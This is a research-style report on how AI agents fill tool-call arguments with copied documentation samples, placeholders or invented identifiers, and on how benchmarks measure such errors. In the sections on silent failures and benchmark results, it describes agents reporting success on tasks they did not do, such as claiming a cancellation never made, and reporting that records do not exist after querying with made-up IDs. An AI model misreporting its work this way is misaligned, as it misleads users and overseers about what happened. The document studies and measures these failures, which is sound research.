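# Copied Examples, Placeholders and Invented Identifiers in the Tool Calls of AI Agents

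## How an agent fills in a tool call, and how a value can be false

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by searching a database, sending a message or canceling a flight. The model itself produces only text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments, and ordinary software then runs the function. The arguments specify details such as a date, a city or a booking number.

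Sometimes the model fills an argument with a value that nothing in the task supports. It may copy a sample value from the tool's documentation, send a placeholder instead of a real value, or make up an identifier in the right format. Researchers have studied made-up values far more often than copied samples, and a figure for one is little help in estimating the other.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle of a tool call. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a description of each tool. The model replies with ordinary text or a tool call. If it replies with a call, the program extracts the arguments, runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools, usually because it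 has written a final answer. The model never runs anything or receives the code behind a tool, so its only information about the tool is the description and whatever the function returns.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps and adds that the tool descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions that the model reads along with the conversation. The model therefore receives the tool descriptions, the user's words and earlier results as one long text, and it writes the call as a continuation of that text. If no earlier call has fetched a booking number, the model cannot look one up while it writes the call.

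Most of a tool's description is a schema, a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. Take a travel company's tool for cancelling bookings:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_booking",
  "description": "Cancels one booking.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The booking to cancel, e.g. BK-10234"
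      },
      "notify_passenger": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Whether to email the passenger",
        "default": true
      }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id"]
  }
}
```

Here `booking_id` is a required text field, and `notify_passenger` is an optional true-or-false field. The description of `booking_id` includes the sample value BK-10234, just as Anthropic's *Define tools* includes "San Francisco, CA" in the description of a weather tool's location. Developers can also attach whole sample calls in a separate field, and those go into the model's prompt too.

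According to *Annotations*, JSON Schema's reference page for defaults and examples, a program that validates a call does not use the default to fill in a missing value and does not use the examples at all. The page even treats a default as one more example. But the default `true` is a usable value when the user has not mentioned emails, whereas BK-10234 only shows what a booking number looks like. In this schema, only the letters "e.g." mark BK-10234 as a sample.

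### One request and three false values

The user writes, "cancel my Friday flight". The only booking number in the model's context is the sample. The agent has a second tool, `list_bookings`, which takes an optional date and returns the user's bookings. The agent should call that tool first, find the Friday flight, BK-77810, in the result, and then call `cancel_booking` with that number. This makes `booking_id` a dependent argument, meaning that the agent can learn its value only from the result of an earlier call.

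Suppose the agent skips the listing and cancels at once. It has to write something after `booking_id`, and there are three characteristic ways to get it wrong:

- BK-10234 is example copying. The model has sent the sample value from the documentation.
- BOOKING_ID_HERE is placeholder copying. The text only marks the spot where a real value belongs. *CAST* (2026), discussed below, also counts "N/A", "unknown" and an empty string as placeholders.
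- BK-88213 is an invented identifier. It has the right prefix and the right number of digits, and it appears nowhere in anything the model has read.

The three errors may look the same to the user, since the Friday flight stays booked in each case, but a person reading the log needs different information to spot each one. A placeholder can be recognized from the value itself. To spot a copied sample, the reader needs the tool's documentation. To spot an invented identifier, the reader needs the full record of the task, because the only sign of the error is that the value appears nowhere else in it.

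### Legitimate sources of a value

A value is grounded when it has a legitimate source. There are five, and all of them can turn up in the booking example.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| The user stated it | The user writes "cancel BK-77810" |
| An earlier call returned it | `list_bookings` returns BK-77810 |
| The schema gives a default | `notify_passenger` is true |
| A change of format | The user writes "11 December 2026" and the call has 2026-12-11 |
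| An inference | "Friday", together with today's date, gives 2026-12-11 |

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use much the same division to study models that judge tool calls. They assign each value to a source by matching text, which works for copies, defaults and changes of format. An inferred value has no matching text, so their method puts even sound inferences in the same "no-source" group as invented values.

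Some arguments don't need an outside source, such as the wording of an email, which the model is supposed to write. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, tags every argument with its origin, and one tag marks values the model creates itself. On a `booking_id`, that tag would mean the model had guessed the value.

The model has the most to do when a value comes from an earlier result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to software, gives the example of a shopping cart. One tool creates a basket and returns the string bsk_a1b2c3, which the next tool needs as an argument to add an item. The server stores the basket's contents, but the model has to copy the string from the first tool's result into the second call. OpenAI advises developers to avoid this where they can. For example, if the program already knows an order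 number, code should pass it instead of leaving the model to fill it in.

Papers differ on how strictly to judge whether a value is hallucinated. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, instructs its judge to accept only values that appear verbatim in the allowed sources, and rules out common sense and typical defaults. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, also accepts values calculated by simple arithmetic from earlier results, and settings that follow from the customer's status under company policy. Read literally, the *CAST* rule would count the correct date 2026-12-11 as hallucinated if the user had said only "Friday". It would also accept the copied sample BK-10234, because it lists the available tools among the allowed sources.

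### Grounded, valid and correct

An ungrounded value can still be right, so finding that a value has no source does not show that it is wrong. A developer might write the documentation with a test account open and use one of its live bookings as the sample. An agent tested on that account could then copy BK-10234, cancel the right flight and pass the test. On FinTrace, a set of financial queries that Ma and colleagues use, 45% of the no-source values were correct. The correct values include sound inferences as well as lucky guesses. The 45% is not an estimate for working agents, because it depends on how the set was built, and FinTrace's wrong calls are correct calls in which a rule changed one argument.

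Conversely, a value can come straight from a tool result and still be false. In a case from *From State to Action* (2026), a user picks an attraction from a list of search results. The next tool requires Q123456, the attraction's identifier in the public database Wikidata. Two of the trained models instead sent museum_001, a real identifier from the correct row but the wrong field. A check that only tested whether the value had appeared earlier would have passed it.

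*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. This distinction covers both cases. The sample BK-10234 plainly influences a call that copies it but does not support that call.

Passing the schema is even weaker evidence that a value is true. In the IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft internet standard, a schema describes a set of documents, and a validator checks whether a given document belongs to that set. BK-10234, BOOKING_ID_HERE and BK-88213 are all text, so all three calls are valid. A developer could add a pattern that requires "BK-" and five digits, but it would reject only the placeholder. Few tools have even that kind of check. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions and found that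 only 15.2% had any constraint a machine could check.

### Neighbouring errors

A tool call can have several other faults, which studies often report under the same heading as false values. An agent that calls `cancel_booking` with no arguments has omitted a required field. One that sends 77810 as a bare number has identified the right booking but used the wrong format. If it labels the argument `reservation`, it has used the wrong argument name, and if it calls `cancel_hotel`, or a `cancel_flight` that does not exist, it has chosen the wrong tool.

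Most of these are easier to catch than a false value. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a check that compares each call with the list of registered tools and their schemas. It rejects tools that do not exist, arguments that the schema does not declare, missing required arguments and wrong types. It cannot reject a call whose arguments belong to another tool if they also fit this tool's schema, because nothing in the call distinguishes it from a correct one. For the same reason, it cannot reject BK-88213.

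Existing classifications rarely distinguish between kinds of false value. The ToolScan benchmark has seven error types, only one of which covers incorrect argument values, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures. A copied sample and an invented identifier would both fall under that type. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), which tests whether models can criticise their own tool use, separates wrong tools, invented tools, wrong argument names and wrong values, but it counts omissions as name errors and format errors as value errors. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) sorts failed arguments into five categories, including invented names and values that stray from the task.

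Wrong values may well be the most common fault in tool calls. *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that writes test scenarios for tools, recorded the main fault in each of its own defective calls. The fault was an inaccurate value in 223 cases, format in 35, type in 31, an omission in 16 and an argument name in 11. The calls came from one scenario generator, not from agents serving users, and the count does not separate copied values from invented or merely imprecise ones.

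### Loud and silent failure

The harm a false value does depends a good deal on how the tool responds. If the agent sends BK-88213 and no such booking exists, a well-built tool returns an error. Once the error text is in the conversation, the agent can call `list_bookings` and try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude usually makes two or three corrected attempts before apologising to the user. This works only if the error reaches the model, so Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that the standard has since adopted, has servers report rejected arguments in the tool result. Even then, an agent that learns only that `booking_id` is missing may invent another value.

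Suppose that BK-10234 does exist and is the same user's booking for a train to Edinburgh. The server confirms that the user may cancel it, cancels it and reports success. The agent tells the user that the Friday flight is cancelled. The user has lost a train ticket and still holds a flight they do not want, and no error appears in the log. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response that reports success but does not answer the request. That definition is too narrow for tools that change records, because "BK-10234 cancelled" accurately answers the request that the tool received.

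Tools that only look things up can also fail silently. Li and colleagues, some of whom work for the company whose platform they used, sent four versions of a query to a commercial people-search service. With the job level "vp" and a correctly written range of company sizes, the service found 28,417 people. With "vice_president", a term the service does not use, it found none. With a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range, it found 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Every response had a success status. When twelve models worked with services of this kind, they noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases, they told the user that something did not exist when it did. A reasonable word that the vendor did not use triggered the failures in these tests. An invented identifier can have the same effect. In a factory system that *The Semantic Training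 Gap* (2026) describes, an agent made up a station's identifier, got an empty result and reported that the station had no defects.

Agents also seem to recover less well from a bad argument than from a bad choice of tool. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that most argument errors cut task success by more than 12%, while errors in choosing a tool cut it by less than 8%. Agents often noticed that they had chosen the wrong tool and switched, but after a wrong argument they tended to accept the result and continue. Larger models coped much better than smaller ones with empty arguments, but hardly better with wrong values. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects may have changed.

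*EVA-Bench* treats the two kinds of tool differently for this reason. The judge must mark an agent down for sending a fabricated value to a tool that creates, changes or cancels something, even when the call succeeds, because "the wrong value reached the system of record".

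## How benchmarks count false arguments, and how often they find them

A function-calling benchmark gives a model a request and a set of tools, then checks whether the model called them correctly. A program commonly does this by comparing the call with an accepted answer, running the call and checking the result, or comparing a database before and after the task. Another common method is to ask a second language model to judge.

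The booking example shows how the methods differ. The right number there is BK-77810, while BK-10234 is the copied sample and BK-88213 is invented.

### Comparison with an accepted answer

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), whose methods several later benchmarks borrow, uses a program to parse the model's call into a syntax tree. The tree separates the tool's name from the name and value of each argument, and the program checks each part against the accepted answer. This method doesn't require a working tool.

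Both false booking numbers fail this check. So does BK-77801, which an agent might send if it looked up the right booking but swapped two digits. All three are value errors, and the comparison shows only that the value differs from the accepted one. A developer would also want to know the cause, because a misleading sample in the documentation needs a different fix from a skipped lookup or a copying mistake.

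*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned questions about 11 databases into tool-calling tasks and sorted the errors of ten models using BFCL's categories. It put each error under the first category in the list that fitted, so a call with both a badly formatted argument and an invented identifier counts once, under whichever category comes first.

Their argument scores have a related limitation, since they cover only calls in which the model chose the right tool. In one version of the test, each question needs a single call. Hammer2.1-7b, a small model specialised for tool calls, had the best argument score there, 0.87 out of 1, but it chose the right tool for only 22% of the questions and completed 17%. Qwen2.5-72B had a lower argument score, 0.82, and completed 47%. Anyone who read the argument scores alone would pick the wrong model. (The models date from 2024 or thereabouts,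 so the figures say little about current ones.)

### Running the call

Two different calls can return the same information, so some benchmarks run the model's call and score the result. *BioTool* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,408 test questions and 34 tools from three public biological databases. A call that failed scored zero. For other calls, the benchmark used a language model trained on medical text to turn the returned data into a list of numbers, then measured how close that list was to the one for the reference call.

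GPT-5.1 scored 55.4 out of 100 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 81.4. Most of the gap came from one database, NCBI, where GPT-5.1 scored 15.5 and Claude scored 79.8. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 93.6 overall after training on similar calls. This suggests that many of the larger models' failures came from unfamiliar conventions for tools and arguments, which a model can learn.

These scores can't be turned into a rate of false arguments. A call may score zero because of bad formatting, a nonexistent tool or an improper value, and a call with a false value can score above zero. If a model sent a sample gene identifier instead of the one in the question, the database would return a genuine record for the wrong gene. That record would have much the same layout and vocabulary as the right one. Since the success rate includes every call with a similarity above zero, the call would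 probably count as successful, though it would fail on the stricter exact-match score.

### Comparing the final state

For tools that change records, a benchmark can check the records instead of the calls. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built working copies of Slack (messaging), Box (files), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar. Agents worked on 224 tasks by writing commands. The benchmark copied every table in the database before and after each run, listed the records the agent had added, deleted or changed, and compared that list with the changes the task required. An agent that changed anything else scored zero for the task, even if the rest was right.

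This method catches the worst outcome in the booking example. If the agent sends BK-10234 and cancels the train to Edinburgh, the list of changes includes that cancellation but not the flight cancellation it should contain. A vague or overgenerous judge might accept the agent's report of success even though the flight is still in the database.

Scoring an agent by the final state of the records is much less useful for counting false arguments. An agent that sends the false booking number BK-88213, gets an error, looks up the right number and cancels the flight will pass. So will an agent that guesses the right number. A false value in a search changes no record, so it affects the score only if it leads to a wrong change later.

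*EVA-Bench* also compares final states, using a hash of the whole database, a short fingerprint that changes if any record does. It tested 12 voice systems on 213 customer-service scenarios, five times each. The best, GPT-Realtime-1.5, left the database in the expected state in 73.9% of conversations. The failures in the other 26.1% include both wrong arguments and calls that the agent never made.

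### Asking a judging model

A judging model can accept a value that differs in form from the reference, such as "11 December 2026" for 2026-12-11. It can also sort errors by kind. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, used GPT-5.2 as the judge for a Chinese-language benchmark of 3,000 queries, of which 2,500 need a tool call and 500 are traps in which the agent should refrain from one. The judge works through each query in a fixed order:

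1. It matches the tools that the model called with those in the reference answer, by exact name.
2. It sets aside any pair in which either call has no arguments.
3. It decides whether the remaining arguments mean the same as those in the reference, given the user's query.

A query passes only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments. Argument errors fall into three groups: wrong times, missing arguments and other wrong values. The judge must follow the reference answer and may not accept a call merely because it looks plausible. This rule helps catch invented identifiers, which usually look plausible.

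Three people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. They confirmed every missed or unnecessary call, but only 93, 92 and 88 of 100 argument errors. Arguments were evidently the hardest part for the model to judge, and perhaps for the reviewers too.

PluginEval's judge does not identify the source of a wrong value. *Agent-Diff* comes closer to doing so. Besides scoring the final state, Pysklo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read 4,032 run records and mark 31 kinds of error, with an extract as evidence for each. One label, parameter misuse, covers wrong argument names, types and structure, and values placed in the wrong field. Another, parameter hallucination, covers IDs, names, timestamps or URLs that the agent presents as real although neither the user nor the run record supplied them. This second label is close to this report's definition of an invented identifier.

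The published rates combine the two labels under "parameter errors". The paper also reports "hallucination" in 36.8% of runs, but that category covers problems such as false claims that a task is finished and excludes invented arguments. However, the paper's own example of hallucination looks like an invented argument under its definitions. An agent opened a Slack conversation, received the channel ID DUPUX56JRI2, then used D01L06A7W3N instead and got an error.

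The judge was also one of the nine models under test, so it marked its own runs along with the others.

*EVA-Bench*'s rule on fabricated values, described earlier, is part of a wider "faithfulness" score, which also falls when an agent breaks a policy or misstates a fee. A system can do better than another on task completion, which is judged by the final database, and still be less faithful. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed the most tasks, but its average faithfulness was 0.36 out of 1. A system built on GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks (60.9%) but scored 0.75 for faithfulness.

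Some speech systems first convert the caller's words to text and pass the text to a language model. The judge then compares the model's actions with that text, including any mistakes in it. If the caller says BK-77810 but the transcript has BK-77310, a model that copies BK-77310 into the tool call has used a grounded value, and only the database comparison will show that it was wrong. Other systems process the audio directly, and the judge compares their actions with what the caller meant to say. If such a system mishears the number in the same way, the judge can count it as an error. A gap in faithfulness scores between the two designs is therefore partly due to the judge using a different reference for each.

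*Agent Seer* uses a judge that scores six aspects of the arguments, including their names, types, formats and values. Under the judge's instructions, a wrong value also lowers the scores for type, format and relevance. One error therefore counts several times instead of once, which makes a call with one bad value look worse than it is.

### Errors that an earlier failure hides

A benchmark can compare arguments only if the model has called the right tool. In PluginEval, GPT-5.4 had argument errors in 17.1% of the 2,500 queries that needed a call, the lowest rate of five models. It also failed to call a required tool in 33.7% of those queries, by far the highest rate. Each failed query gets only one label, so a query labeled as a missed call can't also count as an argument error.

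The published figures can be roughly corrected by leaving out the queries with a missed tool. GPT-5.4 had argument errors in 25.8% of the remaining queries, compared with 21.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 23.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27.6% for Qwen3-235B. This correction moves GPT-5.4 from first place to fourth.

The corrected order may not be the true one, because the models missed different queries. If GPT-5.4 missed mostly hard ones, its remaining queries were easier, and its real position would be even worse. But the ranking on the published rates clearly depends heavily on calls that GPT-5.4 never made.

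The same thing happened on a larger scale in the most demanding version of *Live API-Bench*, where a model has to chain several general-purpose calls. Most failures came from output that did not follow the required format. Because these attempts had already failed in an earlier error category, Elder and colleagues could learn little from them about false values.

### The measured rates

The table shows the rates most directly related to false arguments, along with the final-state failures from *EVA-Bench* for comparison. All four papers are from 2026.

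| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Wrong time | 2,500 queries that need a call | 8.0% (GPT-5.4) to 10.4% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Xu and colleagues | Missing argument | The same queries | 3.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 5.8% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Xu and colleagues | Other wrong value | The same queries | 3.7% (GPT-5.4) to 5.4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Pysklo and colleagues | At least one misused or invented argument | 3,955 runs by nine models | 43.3% overall; 24.1% (DeepSeek-v3.2) to 80.9% (Llama 4 Scout) |
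| *Agent Seer* | Any fault in the arguments | 391 records of test scenarios written by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 58% |
| *EVA-Bench* | Final database not as expected, for any reason | Conversations in 213 scenarios, five trials each | 26% (GPT-Realtime-1.5) to 66% (a system built on Gemma-4-26B) |

The PluginEval figures are the most useful for recent models, but the "other wrong value" category doesn't cover all false values because it leaves out wrong dates. With wrong dates included, the rates run from 11.7% for GPT-5.4 to 15.1% for Qwen3-235B. Some of these values are not false in this report's sense. For instance, the judge rejects a range of dates where the reference has a single day.

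The reference answers also contain some errors. Three reviewers checked the arguments in 250 of them and accepted 98.0%, 96.4% and 97.6%. The 2.0% to 3.6% they rejected is not much smaller than the best model's rate of "other wrong values", so differences of a percentage point between models on that row probably mean very little.

*Agent Seer*'s figure needs even more care because its totals don't match. According to the paper, each faulty record contributes one main fault, so the count should be about 227, or 58% of 391 records, but the main faults given earlier add up to 360. Perhaps ties count more than once. The ranking still seems sound, since a second judging model from another company also put inaccurate values first by a wide margin.

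### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The largest obstacle is the unit of counting. PluginEval counts queries, and *Agent-Diff* counts whole runs, which give an agent many more chances to make a mistake. If an agent has a probability *p* of a false argument in each call, and the calls are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The tasks in *Agent-Diff* need at least 5.3 calls on average. With that many calls, an error rate of about 10% per call would produce the 43.3% rate per run if errors were independent, which is unlikely. Agents usually make more calls than the minimum, so the real rate per call is probably lower. The two benchmarks' results may therefore differ much less than they appear to in the table.

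A third unit is the failure. *Agent Seer* reports 223 inaccurate values in a count of faults. Dividing that number by the total number of faults gives the share of failures that are inaccurate values, not the chance that a call will fail. A model could halve its inaccurate values and still have the same share if its other errors also fell by half.

The difficulty of the queries matters almost as much. Xu and colleagues recalculated their results for a mix with more easy queries and fewer hard ones. GPT-5.4's rate of argument errors fell from 17.1% to 8.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 18.5% to 9.3%. Neither mix is meant to match what real users ask, so these rates are not estimates for a working product.

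Benchmarks also differ in how much information they give the agent. In PluginEval, the model is meant to build each call from information in the query, so it has little reason to invent an identifier. In *Agent-Diff*, 147 of the 224 tasks leave out identifiers by design, and the agent has to find them. In half of the runs behind the 43.3%, the agents also had no documentation and had to work out the names and formats of arguments by trial and error. One agent tried to give a Linear task high priority by sending the word "HIGH", but the service required a number. The agent failed to find the list of numbers and guessed 3, but high priority is 2. This value is ungrounded, but a developer could largely avoid the situation by supplying proper documentation.

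The model that wrote the scenarios in *Agent Seer* had to invent values such as booking numbers, because it had no user to supply them and no database to look them up in. A made-up number may therefore be correct.

### Copied samples and newer models

None of the rates in the table separates example copying from other errors. In PluginEval, a sample date copied from the documentation would count as a wrong time and a copied booking number as another wrong value. In *Agent-Diff*, a copied sample would count as invented only if the judge did not treat the documentation as part of the record. Comparing final states would reveal any damage but not whether a copied example caused it.

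Placeholder copying has no separate rate either, and in *Agent-Diff* one form of it is correct. *Agent-Diff* instructs agents to write a placeholder where an access credential belongs, because separate software handles the login, and instructs the judge not to count this as an error. A simple search for placeholders in the logs would have flagged many correct commands.

A program could count copied samples in an existing benchmark's results by searching the tool's description for every value already marked wrong. Common values such as "true" or "London" would produce some false matches, but a match on an identifier such as BK-10234 would be hard to explain except as copying.

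The newest models in the table are those in PluginEval, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models, which the table doesn't cover, had replaced them by December 2026. Better models may well make fewer of these errors, but we can't tell from these figures how many fewer, or whether copied and invented values have become less common at the same pace.

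## Copying sample values and placeholders from the context

A language model usually gives text a higher probability if it is already in the context. Agents depend on this to copy real values, as when an agent lists the user's bookings and must then copy BK-77810 from the result into the next call. But the sample BK-10234 and any placeholder the developer left in the documentation are also in the context, so the model becomes more likely to copy them too. Researchers have measured this effect for worked examples and for calls that have just failed, but the evidence for sample values in a schema is indirect.

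### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which contain many small components called attention heads. Each head lets the model draw on particular earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Some heads continue repeated patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described these "induction heads" in 2022. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) treats them as a likely source of repeated tool calls and notes that models also have heads that suppress copying.

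Suppose the model has just written "BK-" in the call to `cancel_booking`. If it has skipped the lookup, the only earlier "BK-" is in the documentation, where 10234 follows it. If it has done the lookup, BK-77810 also appears, and the model has to use the rest of the context to choose between the two. A complete sample call might make copying more likely than a sample in a description does, because the argument's name and punctuation would also match the call being written. This is a guess based on the mechanism, and the studies below do not test it.

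### Copy bias in learning from examples

Researchers had studied the same problem in simpler tasks, where the model has to infer a rule from a few worked examples in the prompt. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, used vowel counting. A prompt might pair New York with 2 and Lyon with 1, then ask for Florida, where the answer is 3. They define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the example answers, so 1 and 2 would be copying errors but 4 would not.

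They then looked for the neurons responsible for the copying. Using prompts that had produced copying errors, they raised each neuron's value in steps from zero to its normal level and added up how far this shifted probability between the right answer and the example answers. They switched off the highest-scoring neurons, trying between 1% and 10% of a layer, and kept the setting that gave the best results on more vowel-counting problems. Switching off the same neurons also improved accuracy on other tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capital cities.

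In three small models (GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B), copying accounted for most of the errors on three simple language tasks. The models are old, but the result on unrelated tasks still suggests that copying was partly a general tendency and not specific to vowel counting.

The definition of a copying error doesn't rule out chance matches, which is a problem for tool calls as well. Vowel counts are small numbers, so a model that guesses will often match one of the example answers. To show that the model copied, a researcher also needs to know how often it would have given that answer without the example.

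### How a failed call becomes more likely

After a tool call fails, the conversation normally contains both the call and its error message, which should help the model correct itself. Gumaan tested whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

The test starts at a point in a task just before a call that will fail. It feeds that exact call to the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. It then puts the failed call and the error message into the context and scores the same call again. Gumaan calls the difference the corrective gain:

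*G* = log P(call | context before the attempt) − log P(call | context with the call and its error)

*G* is positive when the record made the call less likely, as intended, and negative when the call became more likely. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

The record changes the context in two ways, since it adds the text of the call and also marks the call as failed. To separate these, Gumaan scored the call in a third context, where a neutral reply ("Call recorded.") follows it instead of an error:

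presence effect = log P(call | call and neutral reply) − log P(call | context before the attempt)

failure effect = log P(call | call and error) − log P(call | call and neutral reply)

The two add up to −*G*. If models simply failed to interpret error messages, they would not favor the failed call, and the presence effect would be close to zero.

The main test used a simulated office with 12 tools. Gumaan made the failing calls by editing correct ones, for instance by dropping a required argument, writing a date in the wrong format or naming something that did not exist. All six models therefore faced the same calls. They had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

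| Model | Rise in log-probability (nats) | Presence effect | Failure effect | Share of four candidate calls, before and after | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 to 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 to 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0% |
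| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 to 0.48 | 27% |

The four candidates are the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones. An exact repeat means that the model would write the failed call again, token for token, if it always took the most probable next token. No model did this before the failure. (For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B the two effects do not quite add up to the total, in the paper as well.)

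The failed call became more likely for all six models, by an average of 17.4 nats, or 1.03 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.8 times as likely. The presence effect made up 83% of the rise. In this test the error message made the call slightly more likely still, perhaps because it repeats the names of the tool and the argument. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error message made the failed program slightly less likely, but the presence effect was again far larger.

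The 19% average rate of exact repeats is misleading because nearly all the repeats come from the three SmolLM2 models. Llama-3.2-1B never repeated a call, even though its log-probability rose by 12.4 nats, because a very small probability can rise a great deal and remain small. The figures in nats show how strong the pull toward copying is, but they are a poor guide to how often an agent will make the mistake.

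Gumaan also varied how the context recorded the failure. The number of copies of the failed call mattered more than the wording of the error message or an instruction not to repeat the call. Making the error message shorter or more helpful had no clear effect, and neither did the instruction. Quoting the call again inside the error message raised the call's log-probability by 0.7 nats, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.3 nats. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong lowered it by 13.2 nats.

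The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, since it shares most of its text with the failed one. A sample call in a schema could have a similar effect. It shares argument names, punctuation and format with the call the agent needs, so it could make both the correct call and a wrong value more likely.

In a smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 tasks on its own, always taking the most probable token. With the usual record, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failed call.

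| Treatment of failed calls | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Usual record | 31% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Description in place of the call | 16% | 33% |
| Failed call deleted | 80% | 33% |
| Failed call blocked from being written | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed call led to the most repetition because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. The two treatments that clearly targeted the copied text, a description and a block, did not help the agent solve more tasks. Many of this model's errors were unrelated to copying. For example, it said it had cancelled a meeting but never called the tool.

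Two incidents in the paper are closer to copying sample values. When the block stopped the model from repeating a call, the model wrote the call again with an extra `error` argument containing text from the error message. In an early version of the experiment, the system prompt demonstrated the required format with a short dialogue, and models copied the speaker label "you:" from it into their replies.

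These results don't measure how often agents copy examples. The repeated text was a failed call among the agent's own calls, whereas a sample value appears in a tool's description, often after "e.g.". Moving the failed call earlier reduced the effect by only 0.9 nats, so some distance from the new call would probably not remove the effect, although these conversations were short.

Larger models may also behave differently. Within each family Gumaan tested, the larger model showed a weaker effect. A line fitted through all six models puts the effect at zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model moves that point to between 20 billion and 79 billion, depending on the model. Gumaan rejects this extrapolation as a prediction, and the paper has no data on models close in size to those companies now use as agents.

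### What models gain from samples

Samples can cause copying, but they also give a model information that it needs and that a schema often leaves out. A schema may describe a due date as text without specifying a format, or list a dozen optional fields without explaining which ones belong together. Anthropic's separate field for sample calls is meant to fill such gaps. The company's engineering post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that samples raised accuracy on "complex parameter handling" from 72% to 90% in an internal test. The post does not name the model or describe the tasks, so the size of the gain may differ for other models or tasks.

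Older research supports this. In *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) gave open models a demonstration for a weather tool that had the same goal as the test question but different argument values. Success rates rose by up to 45%. A model that copied the demonstration's values would have failed, so these models must often have kept the form of the call and changed the values. The researchers picked each demonstration by hand to suit the question, so developers will probably see smaller gains.

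A sample can also help even when it is inaccurate. *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (2024) describes agents that write new actions for themselves, along with descriptions and usage examples. In ablation tests with GPT-4, the examples helped more than the descriptions, even though many were wrong. The examples seem to have helped by encouraging the agent to use the new actions.

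Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on tool choice in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They offered models two identical tools and added a usage example to the description of one. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with the example in 47.3% of tests and the one without it in 41.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 46.7% and 29.3%. Adding the example barely changed the share of tests in which a model used at least one of the tools correctly, which went from 81.0% to 80.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 76.7% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

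The example drew more calls to the tool but did not make them noticeably better or worse. The requests were simple, each with one accepted answer, and the user had presumably supplied the values, so the model had little to learn from a sample and little reason to copy its value.

### When a sample supplies a false value

Whether a sample value helps or harms a call depends mostly on whether the model can get the real value elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates its feature with a tool that creates support tickets. One sample ticket is due on 2024-11-06 and was reported by Jane Smith, whose ID is USR-12345. If a user writes "this is due on 3 March 2027" and gives their own ID, the model takes both values from the user and their format from the sample, so it writes the date as 2027-03-03.

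If the user mentions neither a date nor a reporter, the model could fill those fields with values from the same sample ticket, which are in the right format but false. It could, for example, file the new ticket under Jane Smith's name. But Anthropic also includes a sample ticket with only a title, which can discourage copying by showing the model that it may leave the other fields out.

A sample call can leave out a field only if the field is optional. Anthropic requires every sample input to be valid under the tool's schema, and rejects the request otherwise. A sample call for `cancel_booking` must therefore contain a booking number, so the developer has to explain in the description what the agent should do when it has no number.

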